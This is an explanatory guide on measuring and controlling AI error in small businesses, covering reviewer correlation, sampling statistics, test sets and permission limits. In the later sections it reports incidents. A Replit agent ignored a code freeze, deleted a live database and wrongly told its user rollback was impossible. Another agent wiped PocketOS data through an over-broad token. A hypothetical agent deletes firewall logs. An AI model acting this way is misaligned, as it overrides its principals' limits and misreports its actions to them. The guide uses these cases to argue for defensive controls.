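These tasks include many sentences that people disagree about. Kohli estimates that even ten human votes were worth only four to six independent ones, so some of the overlap comes from ambiguity. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 confident errors by Jev, another specialized judging model, and found that the three general-purpose models repeated its wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Human raters had been divided on most of those items, so ambiguity may explain some of this overlap too. Even so, a second AI's agreement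 with a confident first one is weak evidence that either is right.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

With a 5% error rate, a reviewer that catches 80% of errors leaves 5% × 0.2 = 1%, provided that it is equally likely to catch any of them. But half of the errors may be invisible to it, perhaps because they depend on an unrecorded phone call or because it misreads the policy in the same way as the author. If it catches 80% of the visible half, the errors that remain are

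2.5% + (2.5% × 0.2) = 3%.

Adding a third model, identical to the reviewer, helps very little. Even if it catches 80% of the visible errors that the reviewer missed, 2.5% + 0.1% = 2.6% remain. In general, the remaining rate is

e × [b + (1 − b)(1 − c)ᵏ],

where e is the error rate, b is the share of errors invisible to the reviewers, c is the share of visible errors that each one catches, and k is the number of reviewers. However many the shop adds, the rate can't fall below e × b, which here is 2.5%.

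| AI reviewers after the author | No invisible errors | Half of errors invisible | Bad replies a day, half invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 15 |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 2.52% | 7.6 |

The share of one half is an assumption, and the shop can't get its own figure from the published correlations, which come from other tasks. It could easily get the figure wrong. If it tests the reviewer only with planted errors of the visible kind, it will measure a catch rate of 80% and expect three bad replies to go out each day, when nine actually do. The test has to include errors that the AI has already missed, such as those that customers complained about.

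### Correcting the reviewer's count

A manager may want to use the reviewer's flags to estimate how often the first AI is wrong. If the reviewer flags 10% of drafts, the true error rate is probably higher or lower, because the reviewer flags some good drafts and misses some bad ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both kinds of mistake in 1978, for use with screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI reviewers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

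Let r be the true error rate, f the flag rate, s the share of bad work that the reviewer flags and t the share of good work that it passes. The flags consist of correctly flagged bad work and wrongly flagged good work, so f = s × r + (1 − t)(1 − r). Solving for r gives

r = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

If the reviewer flags 80% of bad work and passes 95% of good work, a 10% flag rate implies an error rate of (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 67 are bad. The reviewer flags about 53 of them and misses about 13. It also flags about 47 good drafts. With this reviewer, the raw flag rate overstates the error rate when fewer than 20% of drafts are bad and understates it when more are.

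To find s and t, someone competent has to label a set of drafts as good or bad, preferably without seeing the AI's verdicts, which could influence the labels. The shop then counts how many of each the reviewer flags. In a small set, a single draft can change the estimate considerably. If the reviewer passes 19 of 20 good drafts, t is 95% and the estimated error rate is 6.7%. If it passes 18, t is 90% and the estimate drops to zero. A very small set can give absurd results, as in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one of the judge's two rates rested on three labeled examples and three of four corrected error rates came out below zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when s + t is close to 1, that is, when the reviewer barely separates good work from bad.

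The formula also assumes that s and t stay the same on new work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labeled pairs of review comments to correct an AI's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of those 65,704 pairs were of a kind missing from the labeled set, and the researchers acknowledge they did not test whether the rates carried over. The retailer would face the same problem when gift returns arrive in December.

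If the shop only wants to know its error rate, it can usually get a better estimate from the same number of human labels by having a person check a random sample. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods for 56 pairings of a model and an AI reviewer on text questions. Even under favorable assumptions, the AI reviewer reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of them, and in none of the pairings on questions with images. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that a judge no more capable than the model it judges can at best halve the labels needed. The correction is most useful to an organization that already runs an AI reviewer to catch errors and wants to interpret the reviewer's counts.

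### Another model, more evidence or fewer questions

The simplest remedy is to use an AI reviewer from a different company. This reduces self-preference and avoids some shared mistakes, but Kohli's correlations suggest the gain may be small. If the change cut the share of errors invisible to the reviewer from 50% to 40%, the shop's remaining error rate would fall from 3% to 2.6%, the same drop as from adding another identical reviewer.

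Programmers sometimes report larger gains, as paddo did after having other companies' models recheck code that Claude had reviewed. Two of those models separately found one of the serious bugs, which made the software count a refund twice after a payment timeout. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude, one of the models being compared, decided which to discard. This anecdote from one developer's projects gives other teams a good reason to try a second model on their own past bugs, but they can't use it to predict how many the model will find.

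Giving the reviewer the source documents should help more when errors are invisible because facts are missing. A reviewer that sees only the draft can judge whether $180 sounds reasonable, but one that also has the order record can see what the customer paid. If, hypothetically, the record and the phone notes reduced the share of errors that are invisible from 50% to 20%, the remaining rate would fall to 1.8%. Direct evidence is still thin. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared ways of giving evidence to an AI judge, but each comparison was a single run with one family of judges, and no person audited the scoring. More documents also won't help a model that misreads the policy.

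Mechanical checks should come before any AI opinion. Pombal and colleagues asked models to judge whether texts followed instructions such as using no commas, which software can check with certainty. The models got between 9% and 19% of those verdicts wrong. The retailer has no reason to accept such errors when a few lines of code can compare two amounts. If mechanical checks removed 40% of both the visible and the invisible bad drafts, those left after review would fall from 3% to 1.8%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) also argues for fixed checks alongside an AI judge, although it tested only one family of models and did not evaluate the judge it proposes.

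A small shop should therefore start with mechanical checks, then connect the reviewer to its records, and only then pay for a second company's model. The first two address causes of error that the shop can identify, but the third helps only if the new model misses different errors, and the shop can't be sure that it will.

### What the team has to supply itself

A vendor can provide the model and the software that runs it, but a small team must supply the criteria and labeled examples itself, because the vendor doesn't know which promises the retailer keeps or which mistakes its customers forgive. Public tests can't substitute for the team's own criteria and examples. They become less useful over time, and Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing the hardest questions takes scarce expert judgment. The retailer's old cases are private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them.

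The criteria can fit on a page. Each should have a pass-or-fail answer and an example of a draft that fails. When two employees disagree about a draft, someone with authority should settle it and write the rule down, because an AI reviewer will miss an unwritten convention. The criteria should also stop the reviewer from rewarding padding. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.3 places better out of eight.

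Labeling 100 good and 100 bad drafts at three minutes each takes 10 hours, or $300 at $30 an hour. Finding the bad ones takes longer, because at a 5% error rate an employee would have to read about 2,000 drafts to find 100. This is another reason to save every draft that staff reject or a customer complains about. A set built only from those would leave out errors that nobody noticed, so someone should also read a random batch of drafts that the AI reviewer passed, with the full records open.

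The shop should reserve some of the labeled drafts for the final test and use only the rest to adjust the reviewer's instruction. Otherwise the instruction may suit those particular drafts but not new ones. The shop should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the shop changes its returns policy. After a policy change, it should first relabel any drafts the new policy affects.

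## How many outputs must a small team check?

A team can estimate how often its AI is wrong by checking a few hundred outputs, even if the AI produces many thousands. The number of checks depends mostly on how low an error rate the team needs to confirm. If the team checks 60 outputs and finds no errors, it can rule out error rates above about 5%. To rule out rates above 1%, it needs 299 outputs without an error. Samples this small will usually miss a disaster that happens once in several thousand outputs, so the team has to look for those another way.

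A hypothetical 15-person accounting practice keeps the books for 80 small businesses. Its AI assigns about 6,000 bank transactions a month to accounts and tax categories. About 5,700 are routine, such as fuel or stationery, and an accountant can check each one against its receipt in two minutes. The other 300 are high-stakes, because the sum is large or the tax treatment is unusual, and each takes six minutes to check. Checking all 6,000 would take 220 hours a month, or $13,200 at an assumed $60 an hour.

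### Drawing and judging the sample

Before anyone checks the AI's work, the practice has to write down what counts as an error. Filing a $12 parking fee under travel instead of vehicle costs may not matter, but reclaiming sales tax that the client never paid does. One workable definition is any entry a partner would change before the accounts go to the client.

Next, the practice numbers the month's transactions and has a spreadsheet pick some at random. It shouldn't take only the transactions the AI marked as doubtful, or only the first 150, because rent and salaries may fall later in the month.

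The total volume of outputs hardly affects how many a team must check. In *Accelerating Discovery* (2025), researchers used a language model to screen 8,482 sources and calculated that they had to check 368 for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. With an unlimited number of sources, they would have needed to check 385. The model's answers matched the researchers' 96% of the time, but it had returned "yes" for only 11 of the 368. If all 11 had been wrong, its answers could still have matched on 97% of the sample.

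A competent person should then code each sampled transaction from the receipt, without seeing the AI's answer or its stated confidence. *AI Output Quality Governance* (Sneider, 2026) describes a University of Mannheim experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data an AI had extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of spelling and digit errors but only 31% of conceptual errors, such as putting a figure in the wrong category. Paying them for accuracy didn't help. If the practice's reviewer also caught 31% of wrong entries, a true error rate of 6% would look like about 2%.

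Two people should judge some of the same transactions separately. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), two reviewers labeled items without seeing each other's labels, and a third settled their 604 disagreements after reading both sets of reasons. The team had refined its guidelines on six software systems, then froze them and reviewed all 40 systems from scratch. If two accountants often disagree about what counts as an error, the practice needs to define errors more clearly before it can measure an error rate.

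### From a count to a range

If the reviewer finds 3 errors in 100 transactions, the observed rate is 3%, but another 100 would probably give a different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of such samples.

The best-known formula is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of checks. Here it gives −0.3% to 6.3%, and an error rate can't be negative. With no errors at all, the range shrinks to exactly zero, as if the AI could never be wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations with 100 test questions and found that this formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page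 from the US standards agency, gives as

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In words, the formula moves the observed rate slightly toward 50% and adds a margin that never shrinks to nothing. For 3 errors in 100, the range is 1.0% to 8.5%.

The "exact" method gives a range of 0.6% to 8.5%. The lower limit is the error rate at which a sample of 100 would contain three or more errors only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, the limits are BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 98) and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 97). NIST points out that, despite its name, this method is no more accurate than Wilson's. By either method, the practice still knows little about its error rate. For 5,700 routine transactions a month, the exact range corresponds to between 35 and 486 errors.

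These formulas assume that each check adds independent information. If the practice took 30 transactions from each of five clients, one client's misread bank feed could produce many of the errors. Kohli's formula for AI reviewers with correlated errors also applies here. If results for the same client have a correlation of 0.1, the 150 checks provide only as much information as 38 independent ones. Sampling at random from all 80 clients' transactions avoids most of this loss.

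### What a clean sample rules out

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). A surgeon with no complications in 60 operations may still have a complication rate of nearly 5%.

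| Outputs checked, all correct | Error rates ruled out | Hours at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | above 9.5% | 1 |
| 60 | above 4.9% | 2 |
| 100 | above 3.0% | 3.3 |
| 299 | above 1.0% | 10 |
| 598 | above 0.5% | 20 |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% | 100 |

If the sample contains one error, the practice would need 473 checks rather than 299 to show that the rate is below 1%. Even an AI with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 checks without an error only 22% of the time. A small team that insists on proof of a rate below 1% will therefore often reject an AI that meets the standard, unless it can do many more checks.

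### Accepting or rejecting a month's work

Manufacturers faced a similar problem with goods they couldn't inspect one by one. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used sampling to test bullets during the Second World War. Inspectors couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but skipping the tests would have risked failures in battle. They therefore tested a random sample from each batch and used the results to accept or reject the whole batch.

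NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the simplest plan, in which the inspector checks n items and rejects the batch if more than c are defective. If checking doesn't destroy the items, the inspector can then check the whole rejected batch and replace the defective ones.

The practice can treat each month's 5,700 routine transactions as a batch, since it can wait for the results before closing the books. Suppose it checks 150 and accepts the month if it finds no more than 3 errors. The chance that the month passes is

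P = Σ C(150,k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 3.

For a batch of N, the average number of checks is n + (1 − P)(N − n), and the average remaining error rate is P × p × (N − n)/N.

| True error rate | Chance the month passes | Average number checked | Error rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 510 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 65% | 2,110 | 1.3% |
| 3% | 34% | 3,820 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5,400 | 0.3% |

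Under this plan, the remaining error rate averages no more than about 1.3% in the long run, because bad months usually lead to a full check. This assumes that the full check finds and fixes every error, which tired reviewers won't do. The plan can also take a lot of time. At a true error rate of 2%, the practice would spend an average of 70 hours a month on routine transactions alone.

The practice can use a pass to decide what to do with the batch, but not to judge how good the AI is. A month's batch passes if a sample of 150 has 3 errors, yet the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.7%. Customers won't wait until the end of the month for a reply, so the online retailer can't use the method in the same way. It can instead use last week's sample to decide whether the AI may keep replying this week.

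### Checking the costly cases more often

A random sample of 300 from all 6,000 transactions would contain only about 15 of the high-stakes ones. Harold Dodge, one of the engineers who popularized acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that inspectors should check more important things more heavily. The practice could follow this advice by drawing separate samples of 150 routine and 150 high-stakes transactions.

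Suppose it finds 3 errors among the routine transactions (2%) and 9 among the high-stakes ones (6%). Dividing 12 errors by 300 checks gives 4%, which is too high, because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only 5% of the work. The practice has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all transactions:

r = (0.95 × 2%) + (0.05 × 6%) = 2.2%.

That means about 132 errors in the month, of which 114 are routine and 18 high-stakes.

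The AI's stated confidence can also guide checking. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI on six kinds of document work common in financial services. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, people could skip checking about half of the output in 17 of 20 set-ups and still keep the remaining errors within 1%. In the other three, too many errors got through. A team that skips high-confidence outputs should still check a sample of them.

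Random checks don't help much with rare failures. If a proportion p of outputs fail, the chance that n random checks include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 50 checks have a 22% chance of including at least one. If the AI sends one client's tax payment to the wrong authority each month, a sample of 150 routine transactions has less than a 3% chance of including it.

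*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes 60 AI-written programs that lacked a rule for a rare condition. A new random sample exposed the omission in 35 of them, where it happened to contain the condition, and the other 25 passed. Instead of relying on a random sample, the practice can search for the failures it fears. Software can list every payment above $50,000, every change to a supplier's bank details and every tax code a client has never used before, and an accountant can read the whole list.

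### Building a test set from old cases

A sample measures work the AI has already done, so to test a new model or prompt before using it, the practice needs a test set, a fixed collection of past cases with known answers. Between 50 and 200 cases are enough to expose serious problems. If the AI gets 4% of them wrong, the 95% Wilson range for its true error rate is 1.1% to 13.5% with 50 cases and 2.0% to 7.7% with 200.

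The practice should draw most cases at random from past work. It can add past mistakes, awkward clients and invented disasters, but it should score these separately, since they would make the AI's ordinary error rate look too high. A second accountant should rework each answer from the original documents, because closed accounts contain mistakes too. In Ahuja's study, one answer key wrongly classified a client as meeting size thresholds. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, and another looked perfect because it made the same mistake. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result.

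The AI must not be able to see the answers. It could see them if the practice uses a test case as an example in the prompt, or if the AI can look up how the practice coded the same transaction last year. For the test, the AI should see the ledger only as it stood before that transaction. The practice also needs fresh cases for the final test, as with an AI reviewer's instruction. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* reports that 40 of 650 programs with perfect scores on the samples used to develop them failed a new sample of the same size. The practice can replace old test cases with newly judged transactions from its monthly samples.

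The practice should rerun the test whenever the model, the prompt or the data changes, and run each case three times, because the AI's answer may vary between runs. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) recommends comparing two versions on the same cases. Suppose the new version gets 5 cases wrong that the old one got right, and gets 2 right that the old one got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 45% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the new version is worse. An accountant should still read the five new errors, since one of them may be serious.

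Ahuja's results show that even a small test can reveal problems a sales demonstration would miss. Of 72 combinations of task, model and set-up, 57 got everything right on at least one run of one case, as in a demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy and, where it applied, the same answer every time. On reconciliation, which means checking whether an account's closing balance matches its transactions, accuracy ranged from 31.9% to 98.6% depending on the model. The model that did worst on reconciliation scored 92.7% across all the tasks, so a buyer who looked only at its overall score would have missed this weakness. Most of the documents were artificial and tidier than a client's real paperwork, so the practice should expect lower scores on its own cases.

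### Amazon's catalog

Before relying on AI to write product pages, Amazon tested its models on inputs for which it already knew the correct output, according to Sneider, who draws on a September 2025 Harvard Business Review article, *Addressing Gen AI's Quality-Control Problem*. It found only about 20% of the results reliable. Amazon then added rules (a weight must have a unit, for example), statistical limits that flag unusual results, and a second AI to look for errors. After these changes, about 80% of outputs passed the initial quality checks.

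The improvement may be smaller than it sounds, because work that passes an initial check may still be unreliable. Amazon also tested the changes on real customers, and 8% of the AI's ideas for product pages increased revenue, compared with 10% to 20% of people's ideas. Few small organizations can afford Amazon's controls or have enough customers for such experiments. They can still make the initial measurement, and they would avoid a bad launch if the result were 20%.

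### The practice's first month

The accounting practice now has enough information to set a budget. The hours below are assumptions. Two accountants each spend six minutes on every case in the test set.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define an error and agree on examples (once) | 4 | $240 |
| Build a test set of 100 past cases (once) | 20 | $1,200 |
| Judge 150 routine transactions | 5 | $300 |
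| Judge 150 high-stakes transactions | 15 | $900 |
| Have a second accountant judge 30 of these transactions | 2 | $120 |
| Check the other 150 high-stakes transactions | 15 | $900 |
| Total | 61 | $3,660 |

The practice added the last task after seeing that 6% of the sampled high-stakes entries were wrong. Checking all 300 costs $1,800 and should find about 18 errors, or $100 per error. Checking all 5,700 routine transactions would cost $11,400 and find about 114, which is also $100 per error. An error in a high-stakes entry could cost a client thousands in tax and penalties, so it is worth checking them all. Most routine errors take a few minutes to correct at year-end, so a sample is enough for those.

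The estimated error rate for routine outputs is still rough. A full check would cost about $35 per error if the true rate is 5.7%, and nearly $300 if it is 0.7%. Three months of similar results, with nothing changed, would give 9 errors in 450 checks and narrow the range to between 1.1% and 3.8%.

Sampling also leaves about 111 routine errors in the books, since the practice has found only three. Those three may help it find others. If two of them involve subscriptions to foreign software, for example, the practice can list every such payment and correct the whole group in an hour. Later months take 37 hours, which costs $2,220, plus an hour or so whenever the practice reruns the test set. Each of its 15 people would spend about two and a half hours a month, compared with nearly 15 hours if they checked everything.

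### Simulated customers and trust certificates

Old cases are less useful for testing an agent that holds conversations, because what a customer says next depends on what the agent has just said. Developers often have a second AI play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of the necessary information at the start and objected less when the agent made a mistake. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

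The choice of simulator also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent completed between 67.0% and 75.9% of retail tasks, depending on which model played the customer. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded in simulation but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Simulated customers predicted the agent's performance especially poorly for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the success rates are out of date. But Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models didn't necessarily make more realistic customers.

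Some proposals go further and would certify an agent based on simulated tests. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a "Trust Certificate" for businesses in regulated industries. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules, and another AI judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios can be deployed, one that passes 80% to 95% needs a person's approval, and the system blocks any agent below 80%.

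In a pilot, the generated scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, not significantly more than scenarios from a model given only the agent's role and industry. When the researchers planted faults in agents, test suites built in four ways caught 40% to 57% of the faults, with no significant difference between the methods. If an agent had four faults and the tests had an independent 50% chance of catching each, at least one fault would go undetected 94% of the time. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that they haven't compared the 95% and 80% thresholds with real incident rates. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. A small team can use generated scenarios for test ideas, but a certificate based on them is weak evidence that an agent is safe to use.

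Replaying real requests is more promising. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write another. The company's estimates of how often the new model would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts for that model were no more accurate than assuming no change. But they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a company most needs to know about such changes before it switches models.

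The retailer can do this on a small scale before accepting a new version of its refund agent. It can replay 200 of last month's requests with the payment and email tools disconnected, and have an employee judge the results in about 10 hours. When the agent looks up an order, it should get the record as it stood at the time of the request, because today's record may show that the retailer has already paid the refund.

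## Which AI decisions can take effect without individual review?

An AI decision can take effect without individual review if checking it would cost more than the errors the check would prevent, and if the organization has limited the damage an unnoticed error can do. Refunding a $9 mug usually qualifies, but rejecting a job applicant usually doesn't, even though the firm may never notice any loss from a mistaken rejection.

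### Comparing the cost of review with the loss it prevents

An organization should review an output when

p × c × L > k,

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss she avoids by catching it, and k is the cost of the review.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and each review costs $2 (four minutes at $30 an hour). If an error costs $50, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $50 = $0.70, less than its $2 cost. If an error costs $5,000, a review saves an average of $70. Review breaks even when an error costs $2 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $143.

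L includes only the loss that a review would prevent. A wrong $180 refund for the lamp is above the break-even point, but if customers return half of what the retailer pays by mistake, L is $90 and the review isn't worth $2. Some losses are larger than the refund itself. If the retailer wrongly refuses a $50 refund, it may lose a customer who would have brought in another $400 in profit. It can therefore make sense to pay small refunds automatically while having a person read every refusal.

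The break-even point also depends heavily on the error rate.

| Error rate | Review is worth $2 if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | $571 |
| 2% | $143 |
| 5% | $57 |
| 10% | $29 |

A shop that has checked 60 outputs and found no errors still can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. Until it has better evidence, it should use the $57 figure, so $50 is a sensible limit for automatic refunds.

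### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to losses that a firm could not survive. Suppose the retailer's agent takes 100,000 actions a year, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying records worth $2 million. Reviewing an action would save $1.40 on average and cost $2, so under the rule the retailer wouldn't review it. Yet the chance of losing the records within a year is nearly 10%. Reviewing every action would be a poor remedy, because it would cost $200,000 a year. Removing the agent's permission to delete records might take an afternoon, but the rule leaves out that option because it compares review only with doing nothing.

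A firm can also fail to count harm to people outside it. If it wrongly screens out a good applicant, it might put its own loss at $100, the cost of a slightly longer search. The review then saves $1.40 and isn't worth doing. If the applicant loses $5,000 in wages, counting that loss raises the saving to more than $71. The firm has to include such losses deliberately, because they never appear in its accounts.

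Errors can also repeat across a batch. Suppose the shop is about to pay 1,000 refunds of $50. If 2% are wrong for unrelated reasons, it loses about $1,000. If there is instead a 2% chance that the AI has misread the returns policy and all 1,000 are wrong, the average loss is still $1,000, but the actual loss is either nothing or $50,000. Checking five refunds before any money goes out would cost $10 and have a 99.8% chance of exposing such a misreading, which saves almost $1,000 on average. This assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent. If she misreads the policy too, five checks are no better than one. A firm can therefore have good reason to check a few outputs from a batch even when none justifies a review by itself.

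Finally, the rule requires an error rate, which the firm may not know. A new use has no history from which to estimate one, and the rate can change once people learn how the system works. If customers discover that the shop pays claims under $50 without checking them, some will submit false claims for $49.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

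Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent ran unauthorized commands anyway. The agent then wrote to Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the deleted data. It also wrote that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of the cause, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

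SaaStr had relied on instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them could block a command. SaaStr hadn't realized that the agent was working in the live database. Giving the agent a separate development database, and no permission to write to the live one, would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent did. Human approval would have prevented it only if the system had made the agent wait for an answer before running a destructive command.

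Replit announced within days that it would automatically separate development and production databases. According to *Development and production*, in Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves. Human review is therefore focused on the point where an agent's work can still destroy live records. This safeguard depends on the user reading the warning, because renaming a column without confirming the new name deletes the column's data.

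A password or token created for a narrow purpose can still carry broad permissions. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the agent used a token, a kind of password for software, which PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. The company's founder hadn't known that the same token also allowed the agent to delete stored data. The last available backup was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full, and made wider use of a 48-hour delay before deletions become final. Nobody could have reviewed the agent's commands in the nine seconds the deletion took, but a two-day delay gives a company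 time to notice that a database is missing.

### What government guidance recommends

The May 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, government guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also favors limits in the system over instructions to the agent. It is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

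IMDA asks organizations to consider how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. Its factors include whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether people can reverse its actions, and whether it handles sensitive information or material from outsiders. IMDA recommends blocking a forbidden tool in software instead of telling the agent not to use it. In a case study on one agent platform, it advises organizations to try forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work. Such a test on a copy of the system might have shown PocketOS what its token could do.

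IMDA lists making payments, permanently deleting data and sending messages among the actions that may need human approval. Read strictly, the list covers every refund and customer reply at the retailer. But IMDA accepts that continuous oversight becomes impractical at scale, and one of its levels of autonomy requires approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount.

Dayos, an automation firm in the framework, sorts its internal IT requests much as the Claude Code team sorts code changes. It asks how bad an error would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

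Password resets are only partly reversible, though Dayos treats them as fully reversible. If the agent gives the new password to an impostor, the company can reset it again but cannot undo the disclosure of anything the impostor has already read. Dayos sells the platform it describes, and its case study gives no error rate for the requests the agent handled alone.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give stricter joint advice in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that organizations should start with limited access and extend it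 only as continued evaluation supports doing so. A refund agent reads names, addresses and order histories, so a cautious firm might conclude that even this use is too sensitive.

Both documents are expert advice, and neither measures how much each control reduces harm or sets an acceptable error rate. Most small firms can't follow some of the joint advice, such as having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. A 40-person retailer can still follow the main recommendations with the permission settings in its payment, email and accounting software.

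### Limits that work when nobody is reading

Read-only access is often the easiest limit to set. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to look them up but not change them. It can still tell a customer the wrong delivery date. It can also reveal someone else's address, so the shop should also restrict which records the agent can read.

The shop can cap an agent's spending in the payment system. With caps of $50 per order and $500 a day, an agent that goes wrong on a Friday can spend at most $1,500 by the end of Sunday. The $50 cap should apply to the whole order rather than each payment, or the agent could pay for a $200 order in four installments.

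Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's framework, caps the total bank transfer its payroll agent can make. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the cap at base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything above it. This would stop a salary with an extra zero, but not two employees' salaries going to the wrong accounts, because the total would be unchanged.

A delay makes an action reversible for a while. The retailer could hold outgoing emails for 30 minutes and supplier payments until late afternoon. Holding them achieves little unless someone looks at the queue or software searches it for warning signs, such as two equal payments to one supplier. Customers also have to wait longer, which matters more for a reply about a broken lamp than for a newsletter.

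In parallel running, the AI works alongside the old process, but only the old process's decisions take effect. For a month, the shop's bookkeeper and the AI might process the same 200 invoices. The bookkeeper must work without seeing the AI's answers. If they disagree on 12 invoices, someone needs to examine only those 12, though this won't catch mistakes that both made. The shop saves no labor that month, so it should count the extra work as a cost of adopting AI.

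The shop can then start by using the AI on only a few cases. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did this with two coding assistants in October 2025. It gave them only to its own employees, kept them away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools through MCP, a common standard for such connections. It is now extending them to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

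A small release limits harm but provides little evidence. If the retailer handles 300 refunds a month and gives the agent 5% of them, the agent handles 15. Even if the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong on average, there is a 21% chance that all 15 will be right. An employee should check each of these early cases.

Once the agent is working alone, the shop needs logs to find out what happened if something goes wrong. Each entry should record what the agent read, what it did and when, and which model and instructions it used. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

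The shop should rehearse rollback every few months by restoring a backup to a spare system and noting how long that takes and what data is missing. If it backs up orders nightly, it can lose at most a day of them. Employees should also know how to restore the backup without asking the AI, which may be wrong about whether a restore is possible.

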